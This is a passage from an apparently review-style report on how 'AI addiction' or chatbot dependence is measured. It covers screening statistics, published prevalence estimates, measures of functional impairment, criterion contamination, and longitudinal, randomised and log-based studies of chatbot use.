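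The main reason is that healthy people far outnumber ill ones. At a counselling service where 20% of visitors had the disorder, the first questionnaire would flag 1,800 real cases and 800 false ones per 10,000 people, giving a predictive value of 69%. Maraz and colleagues point out that if 1% of people have the disorder, half of all positive results are wrong even when sensitivity and specificity are both 99%.

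Raising the cut-off usually improves specificity but misses more real cases. High sensitivity alone means little, because an item that everyone agrees with has a sensitivity of 100%. *Gaming and Social Media Addiction in University Students* notes that most of the nine gaming criteria have shown high sensitivity in young people, but perhaps only because the symptoms are common.

Maraz and colleagues calculated a positive predictive value of 24% for the Compulsive Buying Scale, using a sensitivity of 89.8%, a specificity of 85.3% and an estimated prevalence of 4.9%. For a German internet addiction scale, they calculated only 8.9%. That scale had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 82.4% in a study of people seeking treatment, and a population survey had put the prevalence of internet addiction at 2.1%.

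The 8.9% figure is questionable, though, because the population survey used the same scale. If the scale's specificity had also been 82.4% in that survey, it would have wrongly flagged about 17% of the population, far more than the 2.1% prevalence reported. Either the survey used a stricter rule, or the scale produces fewer false positives among the general public than among people seeking treatment. The general argument still holds, but specificity measured in a clinic may not apply to a survey of students.

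In the Korean interviews by Jo and colleagues, 39% of the children who had screened positive had internet gaming disorder as DSM-5 defines it, and 6% had gaming disorder under the strict version of the ICD-11 definition. The figures are low partly because some of the children had screened positive for smartphone or general internet use.

Maraz and colleagues conclude that a screen for a rare disorder is better at ruling it out than at confirming it. In the example with 90% specificity, 99.8% of the people below the cut-off don't have the disorder, but that is only slightly more than the 98% of everyone screened who don't have it. They also argue that false alarms do more harm here than in much of medicine, because high estimates, combined with frightening media reports about the internet, can cause family conflict. They don't conclude from this that behavioural addictions aren't real.

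If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the apparent prevalence:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first questionnaire, the formula gives (0.116 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02, which matches the 2% at the start of the example. Without interview studies, researchers have no clinical estimates of sensitivity and specificity for AI questionnaires to put into the formula.

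### Published estimates of AI addiction

In *Generative AI dependency*, Revesai (2025) found "addictive patterns" in 32.7% of 248 undergraduates at a university in Zimbabwe, which may be the highest published figure for students described as addicted. In *Addicted to AI?*, Jiang and Wang (2026) report how many of 565 Chinese trainee teachers agreed with single statements about dependency. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a survey of 1,004 Chinese students in which 8.3% reported heavy dependence. The table lists these with the other estimates.

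| People surveyed | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe | "Addictive patterns"; the abstract names no scale or threshold | 32.7% |
| 241 Chinese students, mainly frequent AI users | Total score on the researchers' own questionnaire | 37.8% at mild or moderate risk |
| 1,872 students at six Chinese universities | Statistical profile that included anxiety, sleep and distress | 14.6% |
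| Adults in China and the United States, recruited online | Statistical profile from the nine items of PUGenAIS-9 | 5% to 10% |
| Chinese adolescents, surveyed twice | Five items adapted from smartphone addiction | 17%, then 24% |
| 1,004 Chinese university students | Dependence score of 8 to 10 | 8.3% |
| 565 Chinese trainee teachers | Agreement with a single statement | 31% to 79%, depending on the statement |

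The table doesn't show that AI addiction is more common in Zimbabwe than in the United States, because the studies differ in their participants, questions and cut-offs. The tango study shows that changing the cut-off can change a figure more than sixfold among the same people. Chance matters much less, since if the 248 Zimbabwean students had been a random sample, the margin of error would only run from about 27% to 39%.

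The abstract of Revesai's study gives an average of 18.3 AI interactions a day as a sign of compulsive checking, though a programmer could reach that number in a morning of ordinary work. It also says that 65.8% reported failed attempts to cut down. If that is the share among students classed as addicted, about a third of them did not report such attempts, which are the clearest sign of impaired control.

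Many of the students counted in the 32.7% may really have had trouble. If the true prevalence were 2%, a questionnaire with 90% sensitivity would produce that figure only if its specificity were as low as about 68%. Specificity could be that low if the items describe ordinary use. Researchers would need to interview some of the students to find out which explanation is right.

The share of trainee teachers who seem dependent on AI varies with the question. Jiang and Wang report that 79% agreed that AI had become indispensable to their learning, 54% that their first reaction to a task was to ask AI, and 31% that they couldn't be bothered to check its conclusions. They call these markers of dependency "widespread", but the average score on their four-item dependency scale was 3.89 out of 7, just below the neutral midpoint. A student who finds AI indispensable but checks everything it writes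 would count towards the 79% without obviously having a problem.

It is sometimes unclear which group a percentage refers to. In the survey of 1,004 students, 45.8% used chatbots. The 8.3% would be about 38 students, or less than 4% of the whole sample, if it refers only to those users, and about 83 students if it refers to everyone surveyed.

Researchers also reuse figures outside their original context. Siva and colleagues planned their sample of medical students using the 24% found among Chinese adolescents, who averaged about 13 years old and had answered a different questionnaire. This did no harm because they ended up inviting every student at the college.

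Averaging many studies wouldn't solve the problem. *Estimation of Behavioral Addiction Prevalence During COVID-19 Pandemic* pooled 94 studies and estimated prevalence at 30% for internet addiction and 48% for smartphone addiction. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between the studies. The reviewers rated 75 of the 94 as high quality, although 44 didn't recruit a representative sample or didn't say how they recruited. According to *Subpopulations of Addictive Behaviors in Different Sample Types*, the choice of screening tool may account for most of the variation in estimates of behavioural addictions. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* advises against treating the AI figures as definitive estimates of a clinical disorder.

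### People who call themselves addicted

Asking people directly whether they are addicted avoids the choice of a cut-off, but the answers can differ widely from the results of a symptom questionnaire. Anderson and Wood found that 18% of Instagram users called themselves addicted, while only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk. Their sample was 380 American adults and roughly representative, so these percentages are about 68 and 8 people. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), the 18% includes everyone who at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and only 5% agreed substantially.

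Anderson and Wood conclude that users overestimate their addiction and that most heavy use is habit. This assumes that the symptom scale is more accurate than the users' own judgment. The 2% is also a screening result, and a scale with 98% specificity would flag 2% of a group in which nobody was addicted. Still, the same people answered both sets of questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. Many people probably say "addicted" when they mean they open the app more than they would like.

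The result may not hold for younger users. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María notes that the participants' average age was 44 and recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30. She adds that people addicted to a substance may take a long time to recognise the problem, or may never recognise it. If this is also true of apps, asking people whether they are addicted will miss some real cases as well as counting many false ones.

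Anderson and Wood also looked at where the label might come from. They found 4,383 American news articles published between November 2021 and November 2024 that used the phrase "social media addiction", and 50 that used "social media habit". These counts don't show whether readers picked up the label from the news.

The label "addiction" may itself do some harm. In an experiment with 824 other Instagram users, Anderson and Wood had one group think about their use as an addiction before answering questions about it. Nature Asia reports that this group felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The experiment didn't test the effect of a questionnaire telling people they are addicted, which might happen to 980 healthy people in the worked example. A counselling service could avoid this by telling high scorers that their answers are worth talking over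 with someone, and not using the word "addiction" until after the interview.

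## Checking scores against harm in daily life

Even without clinical interviews, researchers can test whether people with high scores on an AI questionnaire have more trouble studying, working, sleeping or getting on with others. This requires a separate measure of functional impairment, which few have used. Most of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed surveyed people only once. Almost all relied on questionnaires, and just one used an observation rubric, a form for rating what people do. Newer studies often lack such measures too. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, for example, reports that its dataset lacked measures of functional impairment and behavioural logs.

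### Ways to measure impairment

Two general questionnaires on impairment already exist, and neither mentions AI. The longer one, the World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0), has 36 items in six areas: cognition, mobility, self-care, getting along with people, life activities and taking part in the community. People rate how much difficulty they had with each activity over the past month, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme, or cannot do it), as *The Protective Effect of Decentering on the Links Between Internalising Symptoms* explains. A 12-item version accounts for 81% of the variation in the full version's scores, according to *Impact of a Terrorist Attack on the Mental Health*.

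WHODAS 2.0 covers only difficulty due to physical or mental health conditions, which is a drawback for research on chatbots. A student who fails a course after months of all-night role-play might report no difficulty because they don't consider role-play a health condition. Researchers could instead ask about difficulty for any reason, but they would need to check that the altered form still works.

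The Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS) is much shorter. *Breaking Open the Black Box*, a study of an online treatment for depression, anxiety and stress, lists the scale's five items: work, home management, social leisure, private leisure and personal relationships. Each is rated from 0 (not at all impaired) to 8 (very severely impaired), so totals run from 0 to 40. *Application of the Stress and Anxiety to Viral Epidemics-6 (SAVE-6)* treats totals below 10 as subclinical, 11 or more as significant impairment, and 21 or more as moderately severe or worse.

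The WSAS measures impairment due to a named problem, such as depression or drinking. If researchers named "my chatbot use" as the problem, respondents would have to judge what was causing their difficulties, which many can't do reliably. It would be safer to ask about difficulties in general and then check whether people with high AI addiction scores have more of them.

Records avoid some of the weaknesses of self-report. A wrist tracker can estimate when someone fell asleep, and university records show who missed classes or failed a module. Grades can mislead, though, because a chatbot can raise them while the student learns less. One young American surveyed by Milton and colleagues said this had happened. Marks from supervised exams taken without AI would be more informative than coursework marks.

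Researchers can also ask a parent, partner or flatmate how the user is doing. They notice missed meals and broken promises that the user may play down, though a parent who dislikes chatbots may exaggerate the harm. Jo and colleagues interviewed caregivers as well as children in their Korean study of gaming.

Finally, researchers can follow the same people over time. If a questionnaire tracks impairment, people's functioning should tend to worsen when their scores rise and recover when their scores fall. A single survey can't show this or distinguish a student who is failing because of a chatbot from one who started chatting at night because they were failing.

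### Criterion contamination

Suppose a team gives people a sleep questionnaire and a five-item AI dependence scale, and one item on the scale is about losing sleep because of the chatbot. The team finds that the scores are correlated and concludes that AI dependence goes with poor sleep. But some correlation was bound to appear, because the team asked about sleep twice. This problem is called criterion contamination, and it occurs when a questionnaire and the outcome used to check it partly ask about the same thing.

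The effect can be large enough to matter. Assume that the sleep item has a correlation of 0.7 with the sleep questionnaire, that the other four items have no correlation with it at all, and that the five items have an average correlation of 0.45 with one another. The correlation between the total score and the sleep questionnaire is then

0.7 / √(5 + 20 × 0.45) = 0.7 / 3.74 = 0.19

even though four of the five items have nothing to do with sleep. If the team leaves out the sleep item and calculates again, the correlation drops to zero.

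One overlapping item raises the correlation less in a longer scale. With 11 items and the same assumptions, the correlation would be only 0.09. But the PCUS has four items on harm. If each of those correlated at 0.4 with a questionnaire on daily functioning, and the other seven didn't correlate with it at all, the total score would still correlate with it at 0.21.

An AI addiction questionnaire can still include items on harm, since a scale meant to detect harmful use should cover it. But the correlation these items create between scores and harm is not independent evidence that the rest of the scale detects harm too.

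Measures that overlap aren't always strongly linked. Li, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, gave Goh's 11-item dependency scale to 982 students at three institutions in Guangdong, China, and asked how much they felt they had gained from their recent coursework. The two measures overlapped because some of the dependency items are about effects on performance, but the association was only −0.087, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation between students. It was no longer statistically significant once Li and colleagues took account of how often students used generative AI.

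Dependency scores were more clearly linked to persistence. Students with higher scores were less likely to say that they keep working when a subject is dull or difficult (−0.257), and students who did keep working felt that they learned more (0.497). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.128. This result is equally consistent with dependent students giving up sooner and so learning less, and with students who have always given up easily now turning to a chatbot. How much students feel they have learned can also differ from how much they would remember in an exam.

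### Depression and loneliness are not impairment

Most researchers have compared AI addiction scores with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress or loneliness. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a survey of medical students, AI dependence correlated with stress (0.28), depression (0.32) and anxiety (0.34). Similar correlations with distress are common.

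Distress and impairment often occur together, but measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. *The Protective Effect of Decentering on the Links Between Internalising Symptoms* cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.60, ignoring its sign, between a distress scale and WHODAS 2.0, which measures impairment, so distress accounted for about 36% of the variation in impairment. Some people in distress still manage their lives, and a student can sleep through lectures after nights on a companion app and feel fine about it.

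Under the main ICD-11 entry for gaming disorder, marked distress can take the place of impairment, but only if it results from the gaming. A depression questionnaire counts low mood from any cause, so a high score could reflect a bereavement, a bad job or an illness that began before the person first used a chatbot.

People with higher AI dependence scores aren't always more distressed. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and found that those with higher scores were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. Through this lower avoidance, dependence was linked to slightly fewer anxiety symptoms later. The researchers had not expected this and warn against concluding that dependence protects people. One of their explanations is that the scale, which covers insecurity without AI and worry about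 being replaced by it, partly identifies students who are more engaged with their work.

### Chinese adolescents followed for half a year

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the longitudinal study that researchers cite most readily against alarm about AI. The team surveyed 5,057 Chinese pupils in the spring semester of 2022 and 3,843 of them again in the autumn. The average age was 13. Pupils who dropped out differed only slightly from the rest in anxiety, depression and AI dependence.

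The pupils answered the five-item AI Dependence Scale and two widely used symptom questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Huang and colleagues then used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each autumn score from both spring scores. With it, they could check whether depression in spring predicted dependence on AI in autumn after accounting for earlier dependence, and whether dependence in spring predicted depression in autumn after accounting for earlier depression.

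| Spring score | Autumn score it was used to predict | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.104 means that if one pupil scored a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) higher than another on depression in spring, the first pupil would score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence in autumn, all else being equal. That is a medium effect by the conventions for this kind of model, but it is far too small to predict which pupils will become dependent.

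Pupils who used AI to escape their problems or to avoid being alone had somewhat higher dependence scores later, while those who used it for fun or information did not. These motives explained very little of the link between depression and later dependence, with indirect effects of 0.005 to 0.009.

The study did not detect an effect of dependence on depression, and its sample was large enough to make a substantial average effect over the months studied unlikely. The reported figures imply a plausible range of about −0.01 to 0.05. Huang and colleagues conclude that "excessive panic" about AI dependence is unnecessary for now.

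That conclusion is too broad, partly because of when the study took place. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, after the first survey and most of the autumn term. The paper's definition of AI names ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot, but ERNIE Bot was not yet available in either semester, so pupils are very unlikely to have seen that exact wording. Most of them must have been thinking of voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaoai, which few people stay up late using.

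The scoring was also lenient. Pupils rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and Huang and colleagues counted pupils as dependent if their average was above 2. A pupil who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would have averaged 2.2 and been among the 17% classed as dependent in spring.

More importantly, the study's outcomes were anxiety and depression rather than impairment in daily life. The survey had one item about AI use jeopardising studies and relationships, and agreement rose from 9.4% in spring to 14.1% in autumn. But that item was part of the dependence scale, so it can't be used to check the scale independently. The study doesn't show whether the pupils who agreed were getting worse marks or losing friends.

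A cross-lagged model combines differences between pupils with changes in each pupil over time, so it can link depression to later AI dependence even when the depression didn't cause it. For example, an unhappy home could make a child more depressed in spring and more dependent on AI by autumn.

### Adults followed for six months and a year

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and separated their uses of ChatGPT. At a single point in time, people who asked it questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier, and this loneliness was in turn linked to lower wellbeing. This pattern didn't hold over the six months. People who used ChatGPT to organise data had higher wellbeing at a single point in time. Programming with ChatGPT was associated with a decline in wellbeing over the six months,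 which loneliness didn't explain.

The result for programming is hard to interpret. Programmers may have had a bad half-year for other reasons, such as worry about their jobs, and one of the seven kinds of use examined could easily show a link by chance. The study shows why a total for "AI use" can mislead, since asking for personal advice and sorting a spreadsheet were linked to opposite results. It measured what people used ChatGPT for, not whether they had lost control of it.

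A 12-month study found that the link between turning to AI for companionship and loneliness can depend on how researchers measure loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. The countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and the study used four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

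When Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. One of the researchers told 404 Media that chatbot use had a small effect on isolation, and that isolation had an effect of about the same size on chatbot use.

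Perhaps chatbots affect how lonely people feel in a given month without changing how many friends they have. Or a single question may pick up more random variation, some of which looks like an effect. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise caution. Whichever measure is better, a study that used only one of them would have reported a simpler result.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

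Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a 28-day randomised trial with ChatGPT. They assigned participants by chance to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice), and asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, later differences between them probably result from the assigned mode or topic.

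Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, for which they received $100. The study used questionnaires to measure all four outcomes, which were loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use (measured with the PCUS).

According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a later account of the same trial, neither the mode nor the type of conversation people were randomly assigned had a significant effect on any outcome. But with about 330 people per mode, the trial would often miss a difference smaller than roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

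An earlier analysis by Phang and colleagues looked more favourable to voice. They report that voice users were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users when controlling for usage duration. But controlling for duration undermines the randomisation, because participants decided how long to chat after they had been given a mode, and the mode may have influenced that decision. The heaviest users were most often people with the engaging voice and no set topic. Voice and text users who chatted for the same amount of time may therefore have been different sorts of people, even though the original groups were alike.

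The finding that attracted most attention was that participants who chatted more had worse outcomes in every group. The heaviest users reported less contact with other people and more dependence by the end of the trial. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to chat. Heavy chatting may have left less time for friends, or people whose friends were away that month may have chatted more.

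The link between time spent and problematic use is also partly criterion contamination, because the PCUS includes items about spending more and more time on the chatbot. People who do that score higher whether or not it harms them. The links with loneliness and social contact don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that heavy users differed in some way that matters.

The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but with less social contact, and without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether chatbot use caused either change. More than 60% of the people recruited didn't finish. If those who found chatting unpleasant or liked it too much were more likely to leave, the results describe people with less extreme reactions than those recruited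 overall.

### Trials with people who did not chat

A much larger French trial did include a comparison group. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

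The people told to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family in person, although they generally enjoyed the conversations. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might sometimes prolong rumination and leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

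The researchers published their plan in advance as *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. They set out opposing predictions, including that the conversations might help people cope and so bring them closer to others. They also planned to compare everyone assigned to chat with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they followed the instructions. This keeps the groups comparable, unlike the ChatGPT trial's analyses by time spent.

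Counting how many dinners people eat alone is more concrete than asking about loneliness, and it comes closest to measuring daily functioning of all the outcomes in these trials. But participants reported the number themselves and knew which group they were in, so those told to discuss their feelings with a machine every day may have started to notice how often they ate alone.

The effects may also be small. The planned design could detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If, for illustration, the number of dinners eaten alone per week had a standard deviation of 2.5, that difference would be about one extra dinner alone every seven weeks. Such a change matters if it affects millions of people, but it is far smaller than a marked loss of ability to carry on ordinary life.

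Other experiments had less negative results. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) reported a benefit in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. The results may differ because the trials used different chatbots and instructions. Chatbots may also help some people in the short term and hurt others over a longer period.

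These experiments tested the effects of using a chatbot. Daily chats can make a person slightly lonelier over a month without the person losing control of their use. To test a questionnaire, researchers need to know whether high scorers are worse off than low scorers who use AI just as much.

### Self-reports and usage logs

Many researchers hope to learn from logs, the automatic records of when and how people use a service, what they can't learn from questionnaires. Research on smartphones gave them good reason to distrust self-reports. In *Do smartphone usage scales predict behavior?* (2019), Ellis and colleagues compared smartphone use and addiction scales with records from Apple's Screen Time. The scales generally correlated poorly with the records, and people's own estimates of their use correlated better.

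An addiction scale can still be valid if its scores correlate only weakly with hours of use, because addiction isn't measured in hours. But the weak correlation is a problem for any study that uses a high score as evidence of heavy use. It also suggests that answers to items such as "I spend too much time on my phone" reflect people's worries about their phone use as much as the use itself.

Phang and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, did the largest analysis of chatbot logs. They ran classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anybody reading them. Each classifier was a language model instructed to detect one sign, such as a user seeking support or depending on ChatGPT emotionally, or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. The researchers focused on users of the advanced voice mode, and compared especially heavy users with a random group.

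Emotional use was concentrated in very few people. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use, while some of the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide the people most likely to have a problem. When Phang and colleagues followed heavy users over time, emotional use changed little for most of them but rose or fell in small groups. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the changes.

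Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 answers to a short survey shown as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. About 400 of the respondents had enough conversations in English to analyse. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed more affection and sought more support in their conversations. This is some evidence that people describe their relationship with a chatbot accurately. It is weaker evidence about the addiction questionnaires, because the survey wasn't one of them and people who answer a pop-up may be unusually interested in the subject.

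One of the classifiers, labeled "problematic use", checked for signs of compulsive or unhealthy interaction. It could use only what was in the conversation, so it would miss a user who lost a job through late-night chatting but never mentioned it, and it might flag a novelist writing dialogue for an obsessive character. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes and treat their results as describing general patterns.

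Independent researchers usually have to ask users to donate their logs, and the people who agree differ from those who refuse. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, 237 Character.AI users donated their chat histories. Compared with non-donors, they were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer, confided in it more and had lower wellbeing. The supplement's text describes the donors as more intensive users, but its table shows that intensive users were less likely to donate. The researchers corrected for the differences statistically, which works only if their model of who donates is right.

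Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports the study's main finding that people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. The logs helped show what these people talked about, but researchers still had to measure their wellbeing with a survey.

Harm is hard to judge from usage logs alone. Three people's logs might all show two hours of chatting, from midnight to two in the morning. One is a nurse winding down after a late shift, who sleeps until ten. Another is a translator with a deadline. The third, and the only one being harmed, is a student who meant to be asleep by midnight and will miss a nine o'clock class for the fourth time this month.

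Logs can show how long someone used a particular account, at what hours, and how often they came back after deleting the app, all of which people remember badly. The logs may miss use of other accounts and other chatbots. To detect harm, researchers would have to combine them with information from outside the chat, such as a student's attendance record.

### What has been tested and what has not

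The table lists, for the main studies, the measure that came closest to functional impairment.

| Study | Closest measure to functional impairment | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One item on harm to studies and relationships, inside the dependence scale | The pupils |
| Li and colleagues | How much students felt they had learned | The students |
| Fang and colleagues | Contact with family and friends | The participants |
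| Fréget and colleagues | Meals eaten alone and time with friends and family | The participants |
| Phang and colleagues, analysis of logs | Signs of problematic use in conversations | Automatic classifiers |

The best evidence of an effect on daily life is the French finding on social contact, measured as dinners and time with other people, because it comes from a randomised comparison with people who carried on as usual. However, the trial was not designed to check an addiction questionnaire. Hu and colleagues studied problematic AI use and real-life functioning together, but they surveyed students only once, relied entirely on self-report, and say their correlations don't establish which came first.

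No published study seems to have compared an AI addiction questionnaire with WHODAS 2.0 or the WSAS, or checked its scores against sleep recordings, supervised exam marks or the accounts of people who live with the user. High scorers may be badly impaired, or they may be anxious people who manage their lives about as well as everyone else. The existing correlations with depression and loneliness would look much the same in either case.

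These possibilities would not be especially difficult to separate. Researchers could recruit several hundred regular chatbot users, including some from student counselling services, and give them an AI questionnaire, a depression questionnaire and the WSAS. They would also track participants' sleep for a fortnight and, with permission, collect attendance records, then repeat everything after six months. They would then remove the items about harm from the AI score and test whether the remaining score predicts missed classes and lost sleep better than depression and hours of use do on their own. If it doesn't, a counselling service would learn more by asking students about their sleep and attendance than by giving them the AI questionnaire.

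## Asking about harm directly

A questionnaire that asks about harm can still count people who report none if it adds all the answers together. A screen can prevent this by requiring functional impairment, so that nobody counts as a likely case without it, however high their other answers are. The best models come from gaming, where several teams have based questionnaires on ICD-11, which requires harm for a diagnosis. *Screening and assessment tools for gaming disorder*, a review of 32 English-language tools for all kinds of gaming disorder, found that the tools covered the DSM-5 and ICD-11 criteria unevenly but consistently emphasised questions about impaired control and functional impairment.

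Researchers can sometimes measure harm by rescoring an existing questionnaire. *Red Box, Green Box* scored the Ten-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Test (IGDT-10) in two ways. The DSM-5 rule counted players as likely cases if they met any five of the nine criteria. The ICD-11 rule required them to report loss of control, giving up other activities and continuing despite harm, plus damage to a relationship or to school or work. PUGenAIS-9 has roughly matching items for AI, so its developers could publish a similar ICD-11 count from the answers they already have.

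### Which criteria experts would keep

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers questions anonymously, sees how the others answered, and answers again until opinions settle. Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues (2021), in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, used this method to ask 29 clinicians and researchers to assess the DSM-5 and ICD-11 criteria over three rounds. The experts rated each criterion from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (extremely important) on whether it is a feature of the disorder, whether it separates normal from problematic gaming, and whether it predicts that the problem will last.

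The panel agreed to keep a criterion if at least 80% of members rated it very or extremely important, and to reject it if 20% or fewer did. The table gives the results for separating normal from problematic gaming, the distinction that matters most for a screening questionnaire.

| Criterion | Manual | Rated it very or extremely important | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing despite negative consequences | ICD-11 | 97% | Keep |
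| Impaired control | ICD-11 | 93% | Keep |
| Functional impairment | ICD-11 | 90% | Keep |
| Failed attempts at control | DSM-5 | 86% | Keep |
| Lost or endangered relationship, job or schooling | DSM-5 | 86% | Keep |
| Continued use despite problems | DSM-5 | 83% | Keep |
| Increasing priority for gaming | ICD-11 | 79% | No agreement |
| Loss of interest in other activities | DSM-5 | 55% | No agreement |
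| Preoccupation | DSM-5 | 31% | No agreement |
| Withdrawal | DSM-5 | 31% | No agreement |
| Deception | DSM-5 | 17% | Reject |
| Tolerance | DSM-5 | 10% | Reject |
| Escape from a bad mood | DSM-5 | 10% | Reject |

All six criteria the panel kept are about lost control or harm. While 76% of the experts thought preoccupation was an important feature of the disorder, only 31% thought it was useful for telling patients from other players, so the three questions need separate answers. Both the PCUS and PUGenAIS-9 have an item for each of the three rejected criteria.

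The dividing lines between the groups are not very firm. Increasing priority fell one vote short of the 80% mark, with 23 out of 29. The ratings are also expert opinions rather than tests on patients, and some panellists had served on working groups for the two manuals, so they may have favoured criteria they helped to write. Pressure to conform is a smaller worry, because all six criteria in the "keep" group passed in the first round, before the panellists had seen each other's answers. The panel did not rate AI use, but the case against tolerance as a criterion seems at least as strong for AI use.

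### ACSID-11

The Assessment of Criteria for Specific Internet-use Disorders (ACSID-11) has 11 questions about the past 12 months, which it repeats for gaming, shopping, pornography, social networks and gambling. In the version described in *Validation of the Thai Assessment of Criteria for Specific Internet-use Disorders (ACSID-11)*, people first say which of these online activities they do, then answer the questions for each one.

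*Validation of the ACSID-11 for consistent screening of specific Internet-use disorders* (Oelker, Rumpf and colleagues, 2024) includes the questions in English. Three are about impaired control, three about the activity taking priority over others, and three about continuing despite damage to a relationship, to school or work, or to health. Of the other two, one is about impairment and one about suffering. People answer each question twice, once for how often it happens (never, rarely, sometimes or often) and once for how intense it is.

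Oelker and colleagues propose a strict rule for deciding who is a likely case. A person must meet all four of these conditions:

- "often" on at least one question about impaired control
- "often" on at least one question about priority
- "often" on at least one question about carrying on despite damage
- "often" on impairment or suffering, or "sometimes" if the experience is also fairly or very intense

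Someone who thinks about a game all day and has lost nothing because of it can't screen positive. But in the proposed English translation, the impairment question asks whether "your life" has been "noticeably affected by the activity", without saying whether for better or worse. This flaw would matter a great deal for AI, because a translator who has doubled her income with a chatbot could truthfully answer "often".

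The rule can also miss harm that is severe but rare. A student who fails his degree might answer "rarely" to the question about problems at school, because it happened only once, and the rule ignores intensity for that question. He could still qualify through the questions on relationships or health, but it would be odd to require problems in those areas too.

Early tests of ACSID-11 were favourable. *Assessment of Criteria for Specific Internet-use Disorders (ACSID-11)* (2022) found that answers from 985 internet users fitted four factors better than one, which supports treating impairment as a separate factor. Oelker and colleagues then surveyed 1,597 adults in Germany. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.9 for every activity. Scores correlated at 0.46 to 0.61 with established questionnaires for the same activities, but ACSID-11 and those questionnaires often flagged different people.

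| Activity | People who did it | Flagged by ACSID-11 | Flagged by the other questionnaire | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 797 | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| Social networks | 1,455 | 37 | 46 | 12 |
| Shopping | 1,579 | 15 | 174 | 10 |
| Pornography | 739 | 12 | 28 | 9 |
| Gambling | 385 | 12 | 68 | 11 |

For gaming, the two scores had a correlation of 0.61, the highest of the five, but of the 24 players flagged by at least one questionnaire, only two were flagged by both. A good correlation between two questionnaires is therefore weak evidence that they would identify the same people.

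The gaming row also shows that requiring impairment doesn't always lower the count. ACSID-11 flagged nearly twice as many players as the IGDT-10, probably because people have three chances to answer "often" on each main criterion, compared with mostly one on the IGDT-10. Without clinical interviews, nobody can tell which questionnaire was more accurate. Oelker and colleagues say that the cut-off still needs clinical testing and that ACSID-11 should not be the only basis for a diagnosis.

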